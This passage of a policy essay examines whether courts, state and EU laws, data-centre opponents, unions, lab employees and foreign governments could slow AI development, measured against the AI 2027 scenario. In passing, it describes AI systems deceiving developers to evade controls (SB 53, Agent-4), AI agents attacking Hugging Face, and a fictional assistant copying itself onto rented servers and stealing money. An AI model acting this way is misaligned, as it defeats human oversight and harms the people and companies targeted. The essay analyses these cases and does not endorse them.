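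The case supports AI 2027 on speed, because an executive that acts first can get much of what it wants while its opponents are still in court. The appeals court took almost seven months to rule after the March notice, and the dispute was still going on in late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had started removing Claude from its systems.

The government moved even faster against Anthropic's products. Nairametrics' *U.S. court approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement in AI copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government partly lifted a two-week suspension of the company's most advanced models, letting more than 100 trusted organisations use Claude Mythos 5 again. No legislature or private plaintiff could easily have acted so quickly, which fits the scenario's claim that only the executive branch can stop OpenBrain. But cutting off customers doesn't by itself stop a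 company from using a model for its own research. A president could also use the same power to punish a company for being too cautious, and the Pentagon's complaint was that Anthropic had too many restrictions.

### Laws that reach inside the company

AI 2027 came out before the first American laws aimed at the most advanced AI. California's SB 53 took effect nine months after the scenario's publication, in January 2026. It requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. These include cases where an AI deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The scenario's Agent-4 fits this description fairly well, and its developer, OpenBrain, has its office in San Francisco.

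OpenBrain would therefore have a legal duty in September 2027 that doesn't appear in the story. It might well not comply, because its executives think the evidence is inconclusive and could argue there is nothing to report. Even if it did, California keeps the reports confidential, so the public might learn no more than before. Still, a few officials outside Washington would have a reason to ask questions, and an employee could report a breach of the law to them without going to a newspaper.

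New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 is $35 billion, or about $3 million every 45 minutes. Fines of this size work on companies that care about their reputation or want to obey the law anyway, but they wouldn't deter one that believed it was a few months from superintelligence.

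Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It requires outside audits, but only from 2028. If superintelligence arrived in December 2027, as in AI 2027, the audits would start just after it. If events moved at a fifth of that speed, auditors would have more than three years before it arrived. Even then, as Transformer explains, the audits would check only whether a company is following its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough.

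The Great American AI Act would fix that weakness. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June 2026. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent auditors, and developers of the most advanced AI would have to hire them. The auditors would judge whether a company was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe and, if it wasn't, recommend changes. The draft didn't force companies to follow these recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. Such a requirement would be much closer to a power to stop research than anything in the state laws.

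In exchange, the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while still allowing those on deployment. States could regulate products but not the research that creates the danger in AI 2027. On the scenario's timetable, three years would cover the entire intelligence explosion. Leicht, the critic who doubted that investors would fund a secret project, thinks the trade is worth it because the federal government needs to start building expertise now. But if the federal government enforces its rules badly, no state could step in. The bill may never pass. House Democrats opposed giving Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders reportedly had doubts too.

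Around the same time, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models, with a 30-day review period. OpenAI proposed making such tests mandatory, provided that the testers couldn't block a release. The policy analyst Dave Kasten called the order a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about models that companies use only internally. He pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos in-house for about a month before the government knew of it. The government in AI 2027 is better informed, since some officials know Agent-2's full capabilities before OpenBrain formally presents it to them in February 2027.

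On 29 September, leading technology executives signed an accord at the White House on policing themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Earlier that month he had called warnings about AI a "HOAX". The accord is a problem for the view that American institutions will respond firmly to AI, because nobody can enforce it and it was the federal government's main response to a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers.

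The next day, however, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas for documents about their security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing material, Engadget reported. It also planned to seek testimony from their top executives.

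The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which might give voluntary promises more force than Trump suggested. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor checks its systems, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. It has long used this argument against companies that break their own privacy policies. An order in such a case could govern the company's internal security, including for systems it never sells.

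Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had announced no violations or enforcement action by the start of October. The FTC's chairman belongs to the White House's AI task force, which seems more interested in helping American industry than in regulating it. An agency so close to the President is unlikely to stop a project that he supports. The FTC also took months to go from opening an inquiry to demanding documents. That makes it less surprising that the subpoenas in AI 2027 have no effect between October and Christmas, though it's still odd that they never have any later.

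### Refusing permission to build

Local governments have been much quicker. In February 2026, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to block a proposed data centre less than two weeks after the project became public. More than 300 people had crowded into a room built for 80, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Without needing a theory of AI risk, the council changed the plan for the site to rule out data centres and restore the park that the city had originally wanted.

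Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. That nearly matched the total for all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In July, New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres, so a company can finish a building and still have no electricity for it.

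Local opposition to data centres is the clearest case in which the American public has already used leverage against the AI industry. The AI Futures Project left it out of AI 2027, in which OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world without a single planning dispute. The movement also draws far more protesters than the campaigns against AGI. One weekend in July, protesters held 142 demonstrations across 42 states, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

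But the opposition may be levelling off. The number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March, then only to 843 in the next count. The value of blocked or delayed projects fell to $68 billion in the second quarter, though one quarter is too little to establish a trend, and a few big projects can change the totals sharply. The figures also combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, so the half-year total of $198 billion should not be subtracted from the $745 billion that the largest companies expected to invest in 2026. Much of that investment also goes to chips and to sites that nobody is blocking.

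Developers can get round a refusal by moving to a friendlier town or paying to address the neighbours' concerns. For a data centre in Michigan, OpenAI promised to protect residents from higher electricity prices, create union construction jobs and help refurbish a recreation centre. In July, a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, which would address one of the main local complaints while leaving the data centres running. Most local opponents object to noise, water use and electricity bills, so a developer can satisfy them without making AI any safer.

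Companies can also produce their own power, sometimes illegally, so a permit requirement protects the public only if somebody enforces it before the generators are running. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre used 59 gas turbines that had no permits, according to Tom's Hardware.

How much all this delays AI research depends on how soon a company needs the new buildings. Suppose a company plans to double its computing power every year. If opponents delayed all of its new sites by six months, it would have about 71% of the computing power it had planned for any given time. That would be a serious loss, but no local movement has come close to delaying every site. The takeover in AI 2027 has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. It raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, which is equivalent to 16 months of growth at that rate.

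A very fast intelligence explosion would happen mostly on computers that companies have already installed. OpenBrain's data centres are networked campuses across the country, so no single council could switch them all off, and refusing a permit in 2026 would do little to stop Agent-4 in September 2027. If the explosion took five times as long, Agent-4 would arrive in May 2030, and OpenBrain would need many buildings that don't yet have permits.

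## Unions, strikes and company employees

Workers can stop working without waiting for a law against dangerous AI. A strike has force when the employer can't replace the lost output before it has to settle. In May 2026, about 3,500 workers walked out at the Long Island Rail Road, which carries 300,000 passengers a day in and around New York. The railroad had nobody else to drive the trains, and it couldn't make up for a missed Monday commute later in the week. According to the Teamsters (2026), whose members took part, the railroad and the unions reached a tentative deal after three days, following years of unsuccessful bargaining.

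Workers at Covalen, a contractor for Meta in Dublin, had much less leverage when they went on strike that January over redundancy terms. Covalen was letting about 300 people go, many of whom assessed online content, and a strike does little harm to an employer that no longer wants the work. The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) reports that Meta had announced cuts to content moderation in the United States a month before Covalen announced its own, citing greater use of AI.

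Critics such as Jedlička expect AI to provoke more strikes, because the workers it threatens include skilled professionals who can organise. But AI also weakens strikes, because employers can use it to do some of the strikers' work. Suppose a strike costs an employer $1 million a day, and the employer will give in after losing $20 million. The strikers have to hold out for 20 days. If AI can do three-quarters of their work, the employer loses $250,000 a day and the strikers have to hold out for 80 days, while losing as much pay each day as before.

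Many people, such as graduates whom nobody hires, will also lose out without ever having a job to strike from. In AI 2027, companies have nearly stopped hiring programmers by July 2027, and no union calls a strike over AI before the story splits in October.

### What unions have won

In 2023, about 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days. They wanted more money from streaming, minimum staffing and limits on AI. The studios at first responded to the AI demand by offering only an annual meeting to discuss technology. Under the final contract, studios can't treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, and they have to tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated. The contract didn't settle whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts. The timing helped the writers, because AI in 2023 couldn't produce a script that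 a studio would want to film.

Video game performers in the union SAG-AFTRA struck for almost eleven months, from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over digital replicas of their voices and movements. They won higher pay, rules on consent and disclosure, and the right to suspend their consent during a strike, which prevents studios from using their replicas to produce new material in that time. This right directly addresses the problem of declining leverage, but it does much less to stop a studio from using a synthetic voice that isn't modelled on a particular person.

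In the most recent case, city workers in Oakland, California, voted by 94.1% on 22 October 2026 to authorise a strike, according to a Greek news report, newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*. They feared that AI would monitor them more closely and misjudge their work. Their union demanded that nobody lose their job or face discipline because of AI, and that the city give notice of new systems, explain how they worked and negotiate over their use. The city agreed to a three-year contract that requires it to retrain or redeploy workers whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of laying them off. The union then postponed the strike, which had been planned for 5 November.

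Nurses in New York won their first protections against AI earlier in the year, some of them after 41 days on strike. Nearly 15,000 walked out in January, and Workers Revolutionary Party's *New York nurses win after 41 days of strike action!* reports that the last group to settle also got raises of more than 12% over three years. AI was one of several issues, and hospitals needed the nurses at the bedside regardless of what their software could do.

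Unions may still have to enforce an agreement on new technology after they win it. Yale's clerical and technical unions have such an agreement, and they accuse the university of introducing an AI tool called Clarity without the required 90 days' notice. They say Yale invested $150 million in it. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) reports that the unions held their largest rally since 1983 after 14 months of contract talks. One administrative assistant complained that the AI tools wrote "word salad" emails and often doubled the work.

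All these disputes are about the use of AI, not its development. Oakland can promise a clerk another job, but it can't control how fast OpenAI trains its next model. American law also largely bars private-sector unions from picketing one company to put pressure on another. Terms like Oakland's would slow diffusion if enough employers accepted them, which matters a great deal on the normal technology view, but they would have almost no effect on research inside OpenBrain.

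Such contracts do let workers use their leverage before it disappears. Oakland's contract runs for three years, so on AI 2027's timetable the city would still owe its clerks retraining when superintelligence arrived in December 2027. But at the next negotiation, the union would have little left to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens to lose leverage over their governments in the same way under gradual disempowerment.

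Some ordinary workers are closer to AI development. In September 2026, about 14,000 security guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies authorised a strike over alleged unfair labour practices, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). But staffing agencies employ the guards, and a company can keep training a model without them. Electricians and builders could disrupt AI development more by refusing to work on data centres, but they are also among the people who gain most from building them.

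### How long OpenBrain needs its staff

Of all workers, those who develop AI have the most direct power to slow its development. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the fictional company still depends on them almost completely in early 2026. Its AI speeds up algorithmic research by 50% but is bad at long tasks and needs careful management, so a full walkout would stop nearly all of the company's work.

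By March 2027, OpenBrain depends less on its engineers. Agent-3 has taken over the coding, and the company keeps them mainly to manage the AI. In May, a government contract requires security clearances for everyone working on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and people sympathetic to AI safety, who might become whistleblowers. Losing them is only "somewhat costly" because AI does so much of the work. By June, removing every human researcher would slow research by 50%.

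A complete strike would still cut OpenBrain's progress multiplier from 10 to about 5, so the company would lose half a month of progress for each month the strike lasted. But in August DeepCent is moving at about half of OpenBrain's pace. Even if a strike still halved OpenBrain's speed by then, the two companies would be moving at roughly the same speed, and OpenBrain's lead would stop growing but wouldn't disappear.

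OpenBrain could also wait out a strike, because its AI would keep learning to do the strikers' jobs. By September, its researchers can barely follow what the AI is doing. If a strike halved the speed of research from June, those three months of progress would take six. By this rough calculation, the strike would lose most of its force by about December.

A strike wouldn't need to include everyone, however. Most of OpenBrain's staff can't usefully contribute in June, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers still add value by planning and by judging which experiments to run. They must account for most of the 50%, so a walkout by them alone could do nearly as much damage as one by the whole company.

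It is harder to explain why employees' protests save the chief executive's job in October, when their labour hardly matters. The protests probably work for another reason. Employees can still talk to reporters and Congress, and the leak about Agent-4 has just shown how much trouble that can cause. A mass resignation would also badly embarrass a government that is about to announce that it has OpenBrain under control. The White House may also care less about who runs the company once it has its own people on the Oversight Committee.

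On this reading, by about September 2027 employees can no longer slow research, though they can still embarrass the company for at least another month. If events moved at a fifth of the speed, the six months from March to September would become two and a half years, long enough to organise a union.

The episode has a real precedent in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. In both cases the employees used their power to keep their boss. OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, but nobody stops work to support the request. This is more believable because the May dismissals removed some of the people most likely to have stopped work.

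### A union of researchers

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, wants researchers at real AI companies to organise. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, he argues that they don't need an officially recognised union. American law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, including strikes over working conditions. He thinks strikes over self-improving AI would qualify, because such AI would automate the researchers' own jobs. They could also strike over other safety issues, but the law wouldn't protect them from being fired.

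Alexander doesn't think the legal protection matters much, because a good researcher can be worth tens of millions of dollars to a company and is nearly impossible to replace. He also points out that negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. If OpenAI's managers wanted a model design that was harder to monitor, and said that Anthropic would otherwise build it first, OpenAI's researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse as well. This would address the companies' usual reason for not slowing down.

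The plan depends on researchers staying scarce. American employers can't fire people for an ordinary strike over working conditions, but they can hire permanent replacements. That threat is weak while only a few hundred people in the world can do the job, but it becomes serious if Agent-3 can replace them. On AI 2027's timetable, a researchers' union would therefore have to make its demands before the summer of 2027.

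Researchers already have some informal power. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, October 2026) describes a small group of them who challenge executives in public and complicate the companies' negotiations with Washington. Any deal to slow AI, whether among companies or between governments, would have to satisfy this group. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* explains that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit people.

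Employees' power has limits. OpenAI fired three safety employees at around the same time, two of whom had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three warned that the firings had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking up. Losing three employees also does a company much less harm than losing 700, which is a good argument for organising before speaking out.

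Many employees who organise aren't worried about superintelligence. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, helped with a union drive there and resigned in October over the company's military work. She thinks talk of "rogue" AI distracts from decisions that managers are making now. She concluded that petitions weren't enough and that staff should have gone on strike, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

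### The letter of July 2026

Most employees have so far preferred petitions. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter by employees of leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It warns that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

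The copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (TheZvi) reports one count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These shares are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

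Anthropic supported the letter, and OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

The companies could easily agree, since the letter calls for government action and contains no threat to stop work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, objected that it was far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, it would be closed at once. TheZvi replied that the letter needed vague wording to get so many signatures. That is probably true, but a hundred people who refuse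 to work until they get an answer have more leverage than a thousand who only make a polite request.

The letter did help to make slowing down a respectable subject. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to pace development together, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On 12 September, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The attack on Hugging Face could explain all of this about as well as the letter does, and it explains the August pauses better. Still, Kokotajlo, one of AI 2027's own authors, raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose wisely,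 largely because of the employees' letter.

By late November, some employees wanted more than the July letter, which had required nothing of their own employers. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, summarised an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Employees at both companies worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and some thought all new training should stop.

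### Whether employees are the public

Employees don't fit neatly into either the passive public that critics describe or the group that makes the decisions. They don't have the final say, and OpenAI can fire them. But a top researcher is very highly paid, often owns company shares, and has power because very few people can do the same work. Researchers could stop or continue a training run against the wishes of most Americans, and voters couldn't remove them.

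When AI researchers bargain over the direction of AI, they are better described as another elite than as the public. They may be more cautious than the executives, and a strike by them could still save lives. Alexander's proposal would expand the group making decisions from a few executives to a few hundred researchers, but it would give no say to the guards outside OpenAI's offices, who have a much better claim to be the public.

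Employees serve the public more directly when they reveal what the company is hiding, as the whistleblower in AI 2027 does. The employee protest that saves the chief executive does nothing comparable, because it doesn't give anyone outside OpenBrain more influence over Agent-4.

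## Publics outside the United States

About 96% of people live outside the United States. They can't vote for the President who backs OpenBrain in AI 2027, and very few of them work for the company. Their governments appear in a few scenes, but the people play almost no part in the story.

### Foreign governments in AI 2027

In AI 2027, America's allies spend most of 2027 without knowing what OpenBrain has built. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute still hasn't seen Agent-3. In August, the White House gives the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) some useful information and limited access to Agent-3. The AI Futures Project says this is meant to build goodwill for a possible geopolitical conflict. The White House may want the allies' help against China, but it gives them no say over what OpenBrain does next.

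In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes Agent-3 obsolete within weeks. When the New York Times publishes the leak in October, the allies are outraged to realise how little they have seen, and that Washington has "carefully placated" them. The scenario uses the same verb to describe how Washington treats American voters. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

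The coalition calling for a pause includes at least four countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons, yet it achieves nothing, and AI 2027 doesn't mention its summits again. Later that month, the people who want to keep using Agent-4 tell the Oversight Committee that a last-minute treaty seems "extreme and unlikely", and nobody points out that China has just publicly joined the call for a pause. Chinese diplomats had already raised arms control in August. American officials have some reason for suspicion, since a pause helps whichever country is behind, and they would need a way to check that China was complying. But by November China's leader is also scared of misalignment and offers major concessions, so the main obstacle to a deal in the scenario is the US government.

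All of these actors are governments. AI 2027 contains no European election, Indian strike or demonstration in Taipei. Ordinary Chinese people play no part in the events of 2027, and the debate in Beijing is entirely among officials, spies and researchers. The closest thing to outside pressure in Beijing comes from Chinese safety experts, who convince the leader that the danger is real.

In the race ending, the AI Futures Project says "the rest of the world watches the buildup in horror" as America and China arm in 2029. Other countries soon accept robot factories on their territory, because early investors in zones with these factories have become trillionaires. The American and Chinese AIs also design a joint successor, supposedly to help both countries flourish "(along with everyone else)".

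In the slowdown ending, China's public acts only in an uprising that the AIs have planned, and China's own AI sabotages attempts to suppress it. Many countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. No foreign public changes the course of AI development in either ending.

### An American story with a Chinese rival

One objection is that the scenario reduces the world to two countries and a race between them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of China racing towards superintelligence, and that talk of a race could help to create one. He was criticizing the rhetoric of American companies and officials more than AI 2027. But if he is right, the claim that China is close behind, which is repeatedly used to override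 the public in the scenario, would be a much weaker argument in reality. AI 2027 is partly consistent with his view of how the race starts. In the scenario, China's leader distrusts software companies and avoids a big push on AI until mid-2026, when hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the Americans.

Jedlička argues that AI will spread at different speeds in different countries because their institutions differ. The United States has a mix of investors, universities and entrepreneurs that other countries would find hard to copy, and its federal government has relied largely on voluntary measures. The EU has stricter laws and a long tradition of workers' rights and social security. In China, the Communist Party can control both how companies deploy AI and what people hear about it. This is partly why he thinks AI 2027 may be closer to reality than accounts of gradual disempowerment.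 But he warns that alliances could shift and produce conflicts other than the one between the United States and China.

These differences don't necessarily make foreign publics more active. Jedlička suggests that Europe's institutions may absorb job losses and so prevent some of the social tension AI would otherwise cause. A laid-off worker with generous benefits and a place on a training course has less reason to protest. Europeans might influence AI mostly through existing laws and labour agreements, which would be less dramatic than a revolt and harder to notice in a scenario.

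Foreign rules could also spread if they came early enough. Jedlička discusses path dependence, in which a choice becomes hard to reverse once people have built around it. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of the British standard. A European safety rule could spread similarly if companies found it cheaper to build one version of a model for everybody. National rules may already affect how models behave, since some Chinese systems refuse to answer politically sensitive questions. But standards take years to spread, so they would have little effect on an intelligence explosion that lasts from March to December 2027.

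### Five scenarios written in Europe

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the outside advisers, though they don't necessarily endorse the result. CFG chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought and help policymakers test their plans, so it doesn't claim that any of them is the most likely future. It also warns that many people underestimate how strongly society may resist AI.

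| CFG scenario | What people do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | In one ending, they protest in major capitals after a wave of AI-driven hacking | Nobody can recall the models, which are already online; governments later ban the open release of large ones |
| Big AI | In one ending, they protest over lost jobs and unequal gains | No clear effect |
| Diplomacy | Movements in several countries demand oversight; millions of people avoid AI | Governments cooperate on safety and limit the release of powerful models |
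| Arms race | They protest in several countries against secret government projects | "Little effect" |
| Take-off | They protest after terrorists release an engineered virus | Governments tighten biosecurity, but AI development continues |

Foreign publics are more visible in this scenario than in AI 2027, but they usually lose, except in diplomacy. In late 2027, a personal assistant called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams. Investigative journalists uncover the details, and the US President calls on companies to pause deployments. By early 2029, people who refuse to use AI have grown from a fringe into a movement of millions that influences European policy debates. The American and Chinese governments then agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models.

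CFG lists this among the scenario's starting assumptions, so it is not evidence that public pressure works. In the story, the public also needs a frightening incident that does little lasting damage, a British institute that can coordinate a response, and governments that have become willing to negotiate. Even then, the agreement lets companies keep developing stronger models internally. A full licensing treaty comes in only one ending, in late 2031, about four years after the incident. By comparison, AI 2027 has two months between the leak and superintelligence.

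CFG's scenarios also favour Europe, where CFG is based. In one ending of Arms race, the EU and several neutral countries send auditors into American and Chinese data centres, and the EU becomes a third great power in AI. No African or Latin American country has a significant role in any of the five scenarios. The scenarios involve more governments than those centred on Washington, but they still leave out most of the world's people.

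### The computing-power argument

AI 2027 concentrates on the United States and China for a good reason. In the scenario, American companies own 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, including OpenBrain's 20%, while China has 10%. A country with very little computing power can't build a rival system or make much use of someone else's ideas. Russia's spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but the secrets aren't very useful because Russia has no major AGI project.

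Those figures leave 20% for everyone else, which is as much as OpenBrain has and twice as much as China has. Yet China gets within two months of OpenBrain by stealing Agent-2 and putting almost all of its computing power behind one company. The rest of the world would have to pool its computers, recruit researchers and find a strong model to start from. It almost certainly couldn't do that between May and October 2027. But the obstacles are organisation and time, so a group of countries that started several years earlier might manage it.

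Foreign governments couldn't easily switch off OpenBrain's computers, either. AI 2027 estimates that AI uses 38 gigawatts of power worldwide in 2026, including 33 in the United States. Data centres in all other countries, including China, therefore use only about 13% of the total.

A country without computing power of its own can still obstruct somebody else's. It may make something the American companies have to buy, or be home to customers they want to keep.

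### Chips, machines and customers

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If the Netherlands blocked its sales, chipmakers would struggle to expand. But their existing machines would keep running, at least until spare parts ran out, and OpenBrain would keep its chips. The Dutch government is also under American pressure. The machines contain American technology, and the Netherlands has kept the most advanced ones from China since 2019 because of that pressure. So far, the United States has made better use of Europe's position in the chip industry than Europe has. In CFG's Arms race, Washington uses its own export rules to stop European firms from selling equipment and spare parts to China, without warning the EU. European leaders protest, then soften their statements after the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products.

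Taiwan could do more damage. In AI 2027, its chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. Suppose OpenBrain's computing power normally doubles every year, and 80% of its new chips come from Taiwan. If Taiwan stopped deliveries on the day of the October leak, OpenBrain would still have about 91% of the computing power it had planned for December, when superintelligence arrives. If events moved at a fifth of that speed, the interval would last ten months, and OpenBrain would have about 65% of the computing power it had planned for the end of it. Chips already in storage would reduce the shortfall in both cases.

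Taiwan seems unlikely to do this voluntarily. Chips are central to its export earnings, and it relies on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese invasion. A Taiwanese government would need the support of a very frightened electorate to cut off its main protector. In AI 2027, Chinese hawks want to act against Taiwan to take away this American advantage, but nobody in the scenario asks what Taiwan's 23 million people want.

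Foreign customers are another source of pressure. AI 2027 doesn't say how much of OpenBrain's $35 billion revenue in 2026 comes from abroad. If 40% did, losing those customers would cost the company $14 billion a year, about a third of its computing bill. Investors could probably cover that for a few months if they thought superintelligence was close. The loss would also free computers for research, and OpenBrain already holds back Agent-2 partly because it would rather use the model internally.

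Two endings of CFG's Big AI show when a fight over market access might favour Europe. In one, Europe has its own competitive AI company, and it copes when one of the five big American firms carries out its threat to leave and the other four stay. In the other, Europe has no good substitute. It refuses to weaken its laws, American firms begin to suspend their services, and European governments scramble to keep essential digital services running while the American economy booms. Europe has leverage in the first case because it can go without the American firms' products for longer than they can go without European customers.

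AI 2027 doesn't argue that other countries ought to be powerless. Plan A, a later proposal by the same group, would delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). An agreement between the two superpowers is still central. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo discussed how America and China could agree to slow down. The rest of the world has more influence in the future Kokotajlo recommends than in the one he predicted.

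### What regulators and residents have done

The EU has gone furthest in giving itself legal power over American AI companies. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For OpenBrain in 2026, the maximum would be just over $1 billion, about 350 times the highest fine under New York's new law.

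By late November 2026, the Commission had held these powers for less than four months, too short to judge how firmly it will use them. The law also has a gap that would matter a great deal in AI 2027. Its preamble says the duties on models shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenBrain could try to use this exception for Agent-4. The Commission would have a much stronger case over Agent-3-mini, which the company sells to the public, but banning it wouldn't stop OpenBrain's research.

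National regulators can move faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. The order changed the service without a new law or a mass movement, but it had no apparent effect on OpenAI's development of new models. Australia's inquiry into OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, faces a similar limit. Australian officials can investigate what happened to Australian systems, but they would need cooperation from OpenAI or the US government to examine an unreleased model in San Francisco.

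Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, forced a more lasting change. In 2019 they began campaigning against a Google data centre that they feared would use too much of the area's scarce water. In February 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the project's approval and told Google to take climate change into account. Google later said it would restart the permit process with a design that used less water. The campaign took about five years and changed the outcome for one building. Like many American opponents of data centres, the residents were protecting their water supply and had no particular objection to AGI.

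Some workers abroad are closer to AI development. In Nairobi in May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. Their work helps companies train AI and keep it from producing abusive material. OpenBrain still buys training data from human workers in January 2027, so a strike could cause some trouble. But a contractor can move this work to another country, and AI-generated data makes OpenBrain less dependent on data from human workers. A union in one city would have little leverage unless workers elsewhere joined it.

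### What people abroad think of AI

Giving foreign publics a larger role in a scenario wouldn't necessarily add opposition. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries and compared their answers with those of Americans. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A scenario that follows American opinion may therefore exaggerate how hostile the rest of the world would be to AI.

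The contrast with China seems even greater. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos' online samples in China are richer, more urban and better educated than the population, and people there may be careful about criticising something the government promotes. Both surveys also predate the break-ins of 2026. Still, they give little reason to expect that Chinese citizens would have demanded a pause on their own, so AI 2027 is probably right to have the pressure in Beijing come from experts and officials.

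Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. These results make it fairly believable that European leaders would host the summits in October 2027 and that other countries would attend. It is less clear whether European voters would give up American AI products to back the demand for a pause, which Pew's question about trust didn't cover.

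## Why a story of the most likely path leaves out disruptions

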